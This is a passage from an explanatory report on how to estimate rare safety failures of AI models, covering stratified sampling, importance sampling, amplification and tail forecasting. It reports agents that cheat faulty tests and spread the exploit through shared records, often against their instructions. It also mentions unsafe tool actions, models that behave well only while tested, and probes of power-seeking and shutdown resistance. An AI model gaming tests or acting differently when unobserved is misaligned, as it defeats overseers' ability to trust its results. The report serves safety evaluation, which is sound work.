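Memory carries context from one conversation to the next, so a model can respond differently to new and established users. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmless memories of a user's hobbies, work and plans, then made harmful requests. GPT-4o gave harmful replies 14.5% of the time without memories and between 24.5% and 29.3% of the time with them, depending on the memory software. On self-harm requests, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 1% to between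 20% and 40%.

Guo and colleagues attribute this to the model inferring an innocent reason for the request. If its memories include a user's interest in hiking, it may treat a dangerous question about fire as a question about campfires. Adding memories about one theme, such as money trouble, mainly increased harmful replies to requests related to that theme. A pilot that uses only new accounts would miss these effects. Memory could also make a model safer, and OpenAI has been researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone who expressed suicidal intent in one chat starts another.

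### System prompts, modified copies and tools

Many people use a model through products built by other companies, often called operators. Operators write their own system prompts, connect the model to tools and sometimes modify the model itself. The model's developer may not have tested any of the resulting combinations.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on matched requests, first in an ordinary chat and then with tools for tasks such as transferring money or changing a student's grade. Among the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe action once it had tools. The table gives this percentage for each model under three kinds of system prompt.

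| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt with safety reminders | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Safety reminders helped every model, though Mistral barely improved. Encouraging tool use made two models much less safe and the other three somewhat safer. Command R looks safest mainly because it used its tools on only 11% of the harmful requests. Every one of those calls was unsafe. Some of the gap between chat and tool use may come from wording, since the two versions of a request weren't identical and rewording alone can change whether a model refuses.

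Frontier and proprietary models have this problem too. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six frontier models and found that the wording of the system prompt changed the safety of their tool use by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that multimodal models, including proprietary ones, also refused less often when they used tools. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer restored some of the refusals.

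Operators also compress models to run on cheaper hardware by storing their numbers less precisely. They may check that the compressed copy still writes well and assume that it still refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that assumption on six small models. In 7 of 11 copies made with two popular methods, measured writing quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A gentler method changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points.

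Refusal rates can differ more between models than between the compressed and uncompressed versions of one model. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), compression reduced one model's refusal rate for harmful medical requests from 37.3% to 30.7%. Before compression, the five models tested had refusal rates ranging from 10.2% to 74.9%.

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on an operator's own data, is less predictable. *SafeTune* (2026) describes earlier research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples made models comply with harmful requests more often. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data could make a model look safer or less safe, depending on the test and the grader. A model fine-tuned to answer only yes or no may write nonsense in reply to a safety prompt, and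 the score is then a poor measure of its safety.

Averaging across models can hide large effects. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models alone and inside scaffolds, software that organizes a model's work on a task. One scaffold split each question into parts for separate copies of the model. On questions that tested whether a model would flatter the user, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so the average for those two models barely changed. Some of the change came from the scaffold removing the multiple-choice options, so it may reflect the test as much as the models, but either way the score of a model alone poorly predicted the score of the product built on it.

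### Failures that hit many users at once

A sample can cover every group and still miss failures that have a common cause. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the default personality of a service with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Because the same change affected all of them, their experiences of the update weren't independent evidence.

Faults in the servers that run a model can have the same effect. Imagine two services that each handle 10 million turns a day and, over the long run, average 1 failure per 100,000 turns. The first has about 100 failures every day. The second has none on most days, but on one day in 100, a fault drops the safety instructions from some conversations and causes 10,000 failures.

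If a developer tests 300,000 turns on a single day, it has a 95% chance of finding a failure in the first service but only a 1% chance in the second. Testing more turns that day wouldn't help. To have a 95% chance of finding the second service's failure, the developer would need to sample on about 300 different days. A benchmark run on separate test servers might never detect it.

Failures in different users' conversations can also share a cause, for example when someone posts a working jailbreak online and thousands of people copy it. AI agents that work together can spread exploits to each other without human involvement. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. One agent found a way to cheat the system that checked their answers. The trick spread through a shared library of successful work and later through direct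 messages, even though some agents objected.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of spread, with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. Their instructions forbade them to cheat the test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work.

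Catching cheats didn't fully stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each with six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. No work in these networks was labeled as accepted. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. When honest agents posted warnings, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12%, compared with 30% without warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the record showed a cheat as accepted, and in one experiment 82% of agents still cheated after reading a warning.

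The effect varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. Most of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't measure how often such outbreaks start in real deployments. Still, they show that testing an agent alone can badly underestimate how often it will break a rule in a team.

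Teams also provide less evidence than their size suggests. If the correlation between two agents in the same team were 0.1, twelve teams of 256 agents would have a design effect of 26.5, and their 3,072 agents would provide about as much evidence as 116 independent ones. A developer testing agents for use in teams should therefore run many separate teams and count both the teams and the agents in which the constraint failed.

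### Drawing the sample

The developer first lists the strata that might matter for the constraint, using studies like these, user complaints and failures of earlier models. It then uses the rule of three to set a minimum sample for each stratum, such as 3,000 conversations for a limit of 1 per 1,000. It samples more conversations from strata it considers risky, and corrects for the uneven sampling when it calculates the overall rate.

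Suppose a constraint requires the model to give a working helpline to anyone who expresses suicidal intent. The developer divides the relevant conversations into three strata and tests 3,000 from each. These numbers are invented.

| Stratum | Share of relevant conversations | Failures in 3,000 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, in English | 60% | 15 | 0.5% |
| Short, in other languages | 35% | 60 | 2% |
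| Long, in any language | 5% | 300 | 10% |

Simply adding up the failures gives 375 in 9,000, or 4.2%. That is far too high, because long conversations make up a third of the sample but only 5% of real use. The developer has to weight each rate by the stratum's share of real use:

(0.60 × 0.5%) + (0.35 × 2%) + (0.05 × 10%) = 1.5%

It should publish both the 1.5% overall failure rate and the 10% rate for long conversations. Readers need the first to predict the total number of failures, and people who have long conversations need the second to know how often the constraint fails for them.

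In this example, the uneven sample estimates the overall rate as accurately as a simple random sample of 9,000 would, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point. But the random sample would include only about 450 long conversations, so its margin for them would be 2.8 points, compared with 1.1 for the uneven sample.

The overall failure rate depends as much on each group's share of use as on its failure rate. If long conversations actually made up 10% of relevant use, and short English ones 55%, the overall rate would be about 2%. The developer therefore has to keep measuring the shares after release.

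The number of strata grows quickly when they are combined. Twenty languages, five product configurations, four age groups, three conversation lengths and memory on or off make 2,400 combinations. Testing each with 3,000 conversations would take 7.2 million conversations. Recruiting enough real people for every combination would be even harder.

A developer can reduce the number of conversations by testing every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. About 100 well-chosen combinations can include each language with each configuration, each age group with each conversation length, and so on. That reduces the test to about 300,000 conversations. The test can still miss a failure that requires three conditions at once, such as a teenager writing in Swahili in a very long conversation, so the developer should add any combinations it has particular reason to worry about.

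Testing many strata also makes a misleading result more likely. If each of 50 strata has a ceiling set at 95% confidence, at least one of those ceilings could easily be wrong. To be 95% confident in all 50 at once, the developer can require 99.9% confidence in each, which raises the minimum per stratum from 3,000 failure-free conversations to about 6,900. The worst stratum's result may also be partly due to chance. A fresh sample from that stratum will show how much of the problem is real, but the developer shouldn't discard the first result just because the second looks better.

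### When the developer cannot identify a group

Developers often don't know a user's age, race or state of mind, and privacy rules may prevent them from finding out. They can still sort conversations by information the system needs anyway, such as the language, length, tools in use and operator's configuration. For personal characteristics, they can recruit volunteers who agree to describe themselves and share their test conversations, as Seshadri and colleagues did. Volunteers may not behave like people in a real crisis, and it would be unethical to recruit people to go through one, so developers will still need simulated users or donated conversations to test the most serious constraints. Developers can't observe some traffic at all, including conversations with copies of the model that run on other people's computers.

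If the developer can't sample a group separately, it can still calculate an upper limit on that group's failure rate. In the worst case, every failure falls on the group, so its limit is the overall limit divided by its share of use. If a test supports an overall limit of 1 failure per 100,000 conversations and the group accounts for 0.1% of them, the group's rate could be as high as 1 in 100. To lower that to 1 in 1,000 without knowing who is in the group, the developer would need an overall limit of 1 per million, which requires 3 million random conversations without a failure.

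## Estimating failure rates too low to count directly

A test that covers every stratum can still mislead if the model answers each question only once, because its next answer may differ. An input's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's answer to it will be a constraint failure on any one attempt. Angell and colleagues showed that a single answer reveals little about this probability. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They first took each model's most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 answers with the usual randomness.

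| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling more answers per request also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request was sampled a few times, but to more requests when each was sampled more than 1,000 times.

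A request counts toward the 74.0% if even one of its 10,000 replies is flagged as harmful, so the figure doesn't mean that Llama-3.1-8B is harmful three-quarters of the time. The grader may also have flagged some safe replies by mistake. If it did this for 1 safe reply in 10,000, it would flag 63% of the requests even if the model never failed. The result for Olmo suggests that the grader was more accurate than this. If its mistakes were spread evenly, it wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 50,000 of Olmo's replies.

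The simplest way to measure an elicitation probability is to keep sampling and count the failures. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the estimate takes about 100 failures. That requires about a million replies to a single request if the probability is 1 in 10,000, and about 100 billion if it is 1 in a billion.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs far fewer replies than direct counting. The tester samples from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then corrects the estimated failure rate for the alteration. Analysts in finance and manufacturing used the method for rare events long before anyone applied it to language models.

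Let p(y) be the probability that the original model writes reply y to a given request, and q(y) the probability that the altered version writes it. Let h(y) be 1 if the reply breaks the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The elicitation probability P is the total probability of all the failing replies:

P = Σ p(y) × h(y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) doesn't change the sum:

P = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y)

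The second sum is an average over replies from the altered version, in which each failure has a weight of p(y)/q(y) instead of 1. To estimate this average, the tester draws n replies from the altered version, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n. Both probabilities are easy to calculate, because a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) as it generates a reply, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole reply.

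Suppose the altered version breaks the constraint in 200 of 500 replies, and the weights of those failures average 0.00025. The estimate is

(200 × 0.00025) / 500 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. If the tester had drawn the 500 replies from the original model, there would have been a 95% chance of seeing no failures at all.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how often the altered version fails and how much the weights vary:

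relative standard error = √[(1 − r + v) / (r × n)]

Here, r is the share of the altered version's replies that fail, and v is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their mean. In the example, r is 0.4. If all the weights are equal, v is 0 and the standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Direct counting would need 3.3 million replies to match that precision. If the standard deviation of the weights is three times their mean, v is 9 and the standard error rises to 22% of the estimate. Direct counting could match that with about 200,000 replies.

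A good altered version therefore has to fail often, but in the same ways as the original and in similar proportions. Researchers either change the original's parameters or internal activity, or use an earlier version with less safety training. A larger change usually produces more failures but makes the weights less even. Because the altered version answers requests that the original would refuse, the developer should guard it like any other dangerous model.

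### Three methods from 2026

For each model, Angell and colleagues tried several alterations on a tenth of the requests, chose one, and used it on all the requests. Their estimates generally matched direct counts from 10,000 replies but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked on harmless questions that can lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts, and it saved more samples when those failures were rarer.

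Direct counts of 10,000 replies can't confirm a probability much below 1 in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests that produced no failures in the direct count. Some published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, and nobody has checked them.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied insecure code written by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. In one task, the model had to write code to compare two secret codes without revealing anything through its running time. The model failed if it used an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information.

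ALE requires two versions of a model, one with more training against the failure than the other. It amplifies the difference between them to create a series of versions that fail more and more often. It chooses a suitable version by scanning their outputs without labels, and a grader then labels about 1,000 of that version's outputs. ALE extrapolates from this version's failure rate back to the rate of the safer model. It estimates how quickly the rate falls as the amplification decreases by calculating how the probability of each failure already collected would change with slightly less amplification.

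In the secret-code task, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed in a version 5.5 steps away from the safer model, where one step is the size of the change made by the extra training. Suppose that each step back divides the failure rate by five. The safer model's rate is then

12.1% / 5^5.5 ≈ 1.7 per 100,000

If each step divided the rate by four instead, the estimate would be 5.9 per 100,000. The fivefold and fourfold figures are invented, but they show how a modest error in the slope grows over a long extrapolation.

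The main comparison covered 41 failure rates, the lowest of which were a few per 100,000. For 37 of them, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count. On short pieces of code, its typical error was a factor of 1.36, compared with 1.19 for importance sampling with a carefully chosen alteration. ALE needed about a quarter as many labels (14,300 compared with 56,100), but it generated 50,200 outputs, nearly as many as importance sampling. It is therefore most useful when labeling costs much more than generating, such as when an expert has to read each output.

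Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tried to measure much rarer events. For each event, they train a separate altered version of the model, rewarding it for moving toward the event and penalizing it for moving too far from the original. Training requires a signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, but no examples of the event itself. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the signal might be the probability of writing a delete command.

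Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, with GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular word, such as "Sorceress", in a continuation of "Once upon a time", and none was a real safety failure. They chose these events because they could calculate the true probability from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the word to appear, which nobody can do for an event like "gives dangerous medical advice".

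After training on 38,400 replies for each single-word event, the method could make a rough estimate from 128 replies. For GPT-2 events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true value, which is crude but enough to distinguish a probability of 1 in a million from 1 in a billion. For GPT-2 events between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as direct counting, even including training.

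For more common events, the training took more compute than it saved. One sequence of three words appeared about once in 400 replies, and estimating its probability with this method took about 60 times as much compute as counting. For such sequences, the method used less compute than counting only when the probability was below about 1 in 30,000. For events that required several words, it never reduced compute by more than a factor of 35. Many real failures also require several things to happen, so these results are probably a better guide to them than the single-word results.

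| Method | Access needed | Cost | Accuracy in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Model parameters; examples of harmful and harmless requests | 500 to 1,000 labeled replies per request, plus a labeled search for a good alteration | Close to direct counts down to about 1 in 10,000 |
| ALE, by Reichherzer and colleagues | Full token probabilities from two versions of the model | About 1,000 labeled outputs per batch, plus unlabeled ones | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of 3, down to about 1 in 100,000 |
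| Iterative Unalignment, by Yang and colleagues | Model parameters; a training signal for each kind of failure | 38,400 training replies per single-word event, then 128 or more per estimate | Typically within a factor of 15 for rare single-word events, down to 1 in a billion |

Someone who can only send messages to a model can't use any of these methods. The tests used small models and fairly short outputs. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend importance sampling to models that reason before answering and to whole conversations with a simulated user, but they haven't tested either extension. Longer outputs would make the weights harder to control, because each weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the two versions' probabilities differed by 1% in the same direction on each of 1,000 tokens, the weight would change by a factor of about 21,000.

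### Sampling only the original model

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the original model instead of an altered version. The method generates many replies at once and pauses at set points to copy the partial replies that seem to be heading toward a failure and drop some of the others. It adjusts the replies' weights so that their total stays the same.

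Suppose 1,000 partial replies each have a weight of 1/1,000, and 10 of them look dangerous. The method might replace those 10 with 500 copies, each with a weight of 1/50,000. If 25 of the copies end in failure, they add 25/50,000, or 1 in 2,000, to the estimate. The method needs access to the model's internal activity to decide which partial replies look dangerous. Choosing poorly which replies to copy makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

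Liu and colleagues compared their method with the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, using three harmful requests and 1,024 samples for each. The average estimates from importance sampling were off by 31% to 129%, and those from the new method by 14% to 26%. This is weak evidence against importance sampling. For two of the three requests, the altered model failed less often than the original, so the alteration was clearly a bad choice. The failures also weren't very rare. The original model failed on those two requests 2.6% and 3.8% of the time, so counting failures in 1,024 replies would have given a relative standard error of less than 20%. The comparison shows that importance sampling can do worse than counting when the alteration is badly chosen.

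### When the altered version fails differently

Importance sampling can badly underestimate the failure rate if the original model fails in a way that the altered version rarely does. For example, suppose an agent must not destroy a user's files, but the original model deletes them in 1 task in a million and overwrites them in 1 in 100,000. The altered version deletes files very often but almost never overwrites them. In 500 samples from the altered version, the tester would probably see only deletions and estimate a failure rate of 1 in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

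The method is still correct on average because, very rarely, an overwritten file would turn up with an enormous weight. But a tester who runs it once will nearly always get an estimate that is too low.

Reichherzer and colleagues found a real example in an encryption task. Direct counting found 21 failures in about 175,000 programs, and none of the failing programs appeared among the amplified version's failures. Importance sampling gave an estimate 77 times too low, and a more carefully chosen alteration still gave one about 60 times too low. ALE's extrapolation was only 31% too high, because it needs the slope of the failure rate, not a sample of every kind of failure.

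But extrapolation goes wrong if the slope changes. For the version with less security training on the same encryption task, ALE's estimate was five times too high, while importance sampling's was about a third too high. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore calculate both estimates from the same outputs. A large disagreement is a good reason to distrust at least one of them, although both can be wrong even when they agree.

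A single output can also dominate an estimate. When Reichherzer and colleagues varied the amplification, they found a case in which one output supplied 99.1% of the total weight. At the next setting, that output didn't appear in the sample, and the estimate was 283 times too low. The typical error across all cases at that setting was only a factor of 1.33, so an average would have hidden the problem.

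Testers can look for such cases by checking how evenly the weight is spread across the failures. Uneven weights are a warning, but Yang and colleagues point out that even weights don't prove the estimate is sound. The replies with the largest weights are the ones the altered version is least likely to write, so they may be missing from the sample.

The tester can check an importance sampling estimate against a moderate number of ordinary replies from the original model. If the estimated failure rate is 1 in a million, 100,000 replies should contain two or more failures only about 0.5% of the time, so if the tester finds two, the estimate is almost certainly too low. Finding none doesn't confirm the estimate, since by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. The tester should also read any failures found, because the altered version may never have produced failures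 of that kind.

Changing the definition of a failure can create the same problem. In another test, Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model produced toxic text, then lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic. When they reused the old samples, Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low, because its altered version of the model had been tuned to the narrower definition. Estimates from the original model's weighted samples were off by 1% to 14%. A developer that revises a constraint should therefore draw new importance samples, even if it still has all the old outputs.

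### Grader errors in rare-event estimates

When failures are rare, even an accurate grader can ruin the estimate. In the example with 500 samples, the altered version writes 300 safe replies. The original model writes safe replies nearly all the time and the altered version only 60% of the time, so their weights average about 1.67, compared with 0.00025 for the failures. If the grader wrongly flags just one typical safe reply, the estimate becomes

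(0.05 + 1.67) / 500 ≈ 0.0034

or about 1 in 290 instead of 1 in 10,000. People should therefore read every flagged output with a large weight. There are usually few of them, so this costs little. But the tester can't just discard them, since a real failure with a large weight may be the most important output in the sample.

When the grader misses failures, the estimated failure rate is too low, especially if the grader tends to miss the kinds that the original model is most likely to produce.

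Automated tests of computer code can give wrong results too. In one of the ALE tasks, the model had to write a program that converted files from one format to another without running malicious instructions hidden in them. By direct count, 13 of 150,000 programs from two versions of the model failed the security test. All 13 used the safe way of loading the file. They failed because they didn't handle the resulting error properly, which is a bug but doesn't show that the malicious instructions could run.

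These two versions were also among those whose amplified outputs contained few or none of the original's failures. For one of them, importance sampling gave an estimate about 4% as large as the counted rate. That was a poor estimate of the test's failure rate, but it may have been closer to the rate of dangerous programs.

### Rewording the request

Even an accurate elicitation probability applies to only one input. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. Rewording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For Llama-3.1-8B, one rewording of a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender raised the probability from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. For Phi-4, rewording a question about spreading xenophobia raised it from about 1 in a million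 to 19%.

These are the worst of 25 wordings, so chance errors in the estimates may have exaggerated the increases. But the increases weren't just noise, because harmful replies did appear sooner when Angell and colleagues directly sampled replies to the wordings with the highest estimates. Some rewordings also changed the meaning slightly, as when "feel inferior" became "belittle", but users' own versions of a question will differ at least that much.

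The average elicitation probability over many wordings can depend almost entirely on the worst one. If 24 wordings each have a probability of 1 in a million and the 25th has a probability of 19%, the average is about 1 in 130. A tester who tried only one of the first 24 would conclude that the model was thousands of times safer than it is.

As with strata, each wording counts toward the overall failure rate in proportion to its share of real use. The worst wording therefore matters little unless many people use it, for example because it is the most natural way to ask in some dialect. With a limited budget, it is usually better to test many wordings roughly than to measure one precisely. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst elicitation probability among requests they hadn't tested.

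### Searching for rare inputs

Some failures depend almost entirely on the input. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, introduced a way to measure these. To remove chance from the model's replies, Wu and Hilton always took its most likely next token. They then estimated how often a random input would make the model produce a particular token.

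Importance sampling works here too, but the tester alters the distribution of inputs instead of the model. If p(x) is the probability of input x in ordinary use and q(x) is its probability in the altered distribution, each input that causes the failure is weighted by p(x)/q(x). Wu and Hilton tried this on very small models, with one to four layers, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They limited each method to the computation needed for about 65,000 runs of the model. Ordinary sampling would almost never find a failure in that many runs. Importance sampling was the most accurate method overall.

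The experiments were far simpler than real use. Each input token was chosen at random, independently of the others, unlike the words in a sentence someone writes. The failure was a single output token, which a developer could block with a filter. Using a grader to judge whole replies would be more realistic but require much more computation.

Importance sampling also requires finding at least one input that causes the failure. ARC gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any input into a random-looking string. Finding an input that produces a particular string is practically impossible, but the probability of that string is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A similar problem could arise with a model that behaves well until it sees a sign that it is no longer being tested. If nobody can guess the sign, a search for inputs that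 trigger the failure may find none.

For such cases, Wu and Hilton also tried methods that fit a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity and use it to estimate the probability of extreme values. These methods don't need to find a triggering input, but they were less accurate than importance sampling in the paper's experiments.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, worked on the same problem with similar small models. They point out that importance sampling often estimates the probability of the rarest events as exactly zero because it hasn't found any input that triggers them.

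One method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, the model's internal activity might have a 1 in 10 chance of reaching a first level on the way to a failure, and then a 1 in 10 chance of reaching each further level from the one before. With nine levels, the probability of the failure is 1 in a billion, but the method only has to estimate probabilities of 1 in 10. However, it relies on an approximate description of the model's normal activity, and the estimate is biased if that description is wrong.

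When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, this method beat the best earlier method based on internal activity on the one-layer and four-layer models, and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model may prefer overestimates, since underestimating a serious failure usually does more harm than investigating a false alarm. If a search finds no triggering inputs, the developer should report the number of inputs tried rather than a failure rate of zero.

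## Forecasting the worst inputs at larger volumes

A developer can measure the elicitation probability of every input in its test set and still know little about the worst input it will receive after release. A test of 1,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including one of the riskiest 1 in 100,000, while a service that handles a million inputs will receive about ten of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced a way to forecast how dangerous those inputs will be without finding any of them. They measure how quickly the elicitation probability rises among the riskiest test inputs, then assume that it keeps rising the same way among rarer ones.

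### Fitting and extending the line

The developer starts with a sample of the inputs it expects after release and measures the elicitation probability p of each one. Even if the model answers every input safely on the first try, these probabilities show how likely each input was to cause a failure. Jones and colleagues usually calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities, which takes a single run of the model. For a broader definition of failure, the developer has to sample many replies to each input or use importance sampling.

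It then converts each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, and however high it goes, the corresponding probability never exceeds 1. Next, the developer ranks the inputs by score and fits a straight line to the ten highest:

ln(share of inputs scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

In a test of 1,000 inputs, the highest score marks the top 0.1% of inputs and the tenth highest marks the top 1%. The developer then extends the line to the score that only 1 input in n exceeds, −(ln n + b)/a, and converts that score back into a probability.

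For example, suppose the top 1% of inputs have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least 0.001. Each tenfold increase in rarity then adds 0.29 to the score.

| Share of inputs at or above this level | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.006 | Forecast |
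| 1 in 100,000 | −1.36 | 0.02 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | −1.07 | 0.05 | Forecast |

The worst of 100,000 inputs would therefore cause a failure about once in 50 attempts, although the worst input in the test did so only once in 1,000. Without the conversion to scores, a straight line through the logarithms of the probabilities would give a failure probability of 10% for the top 1 in 100,000 and an impossible 1,000% for the top 1 in 10 million.

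Extending the line further magnifies small errors in the test. If the top 0.1% had reached 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast for the top 1 in 100,000 would be about 0.006. If they had reached 0.002, it would be about 0.06.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel, has a tail that is straight on this plot. Jones and colleagues argue informally that elicitation scores should be of the Gumbel type, by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. They don't prove it, so a developer has to check the fit for each model and constraint.

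### Three measures of deployment risk

The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n inputs that the system receives:

max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The forecast for the worst of n inputs is the value on the line that 1 input in n exceeds, which is 0.02 for 100,000 inputs in the example. This forecast matters most when people can find the worst input and reuse it, as with a jailbreak posted online.

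The behavior frequency is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold τ:

share of inputs with p > τ

To forecast it, the developer reads the line in reverse, from probability to rarity. With a threshold of 0.1, the line in the example gives about 1 input in 6.6 million. This measure counts only inputs that cause failures fairly reliably and ignores those that do so once in a thousand attempts.

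The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each input once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk, the probability of at least one failure, is the measure to use for a failure that must never happen even once. It can be high even when no single input is very dangerous. On the example's line, the riskiest 1% of inputs have an average elicitation probability of about 0.00055. About 1,000 of every 100,000 inputs belong to this group, and they would cause 0.55 failures on average. The aggregate risk is then about 42%, although the worst input would probably fail only 2% of the time. Over a million inputs, the aggregate risk would be more than 99%.

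### Tests on older Claude models

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts in early 2025 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained to refuse requests. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, they had another model write 100,000 prompts that tried to elicit a key piece of information. They divided these prompts into test and deployment sets, made forecasts from the test sets and compared them with the results on the deployment sets. For worst-query risk, the test sets had 100 to 1,000 prompts and the deployment sets 10,000 to 90,000.

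Overall, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. For misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, the share was 86%. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline, a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

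| Measure | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error for worst-query risk was 1.7 orders of magnitude, even though 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These were mostly errors about tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. Testing 1,000 prompts instead of 100 cut the typical error in worst-query risk by almost a factor of five.

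The log-normal baseline became less accurate at forecasting behavior frequency as the test grew. More data improved its fit to ordinary prompts, but dangerous prompts didn't follow the same curve.

Angell and colleagues object that these forecasts relied on hand-crafted proxies for risk. The probability of one fixed sentence leaves out every other wording that reveals the same information, so the true probability of a harmful reply is higher. Jones and colleagues partly addressed this by sampling 100 to 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looking for a key term anywhere in each one. A developer would most want to know about cases in which no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but at least one deployment prompt did. The forecast correctly exceeded 0.5 in 75% of these cases.

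They also forecast harmful choices that nobody was trying to cause. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. However, a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does as an agent.

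### Why forecasts go wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the forecast error into three parts: noise, curvature and missing kinds of input.

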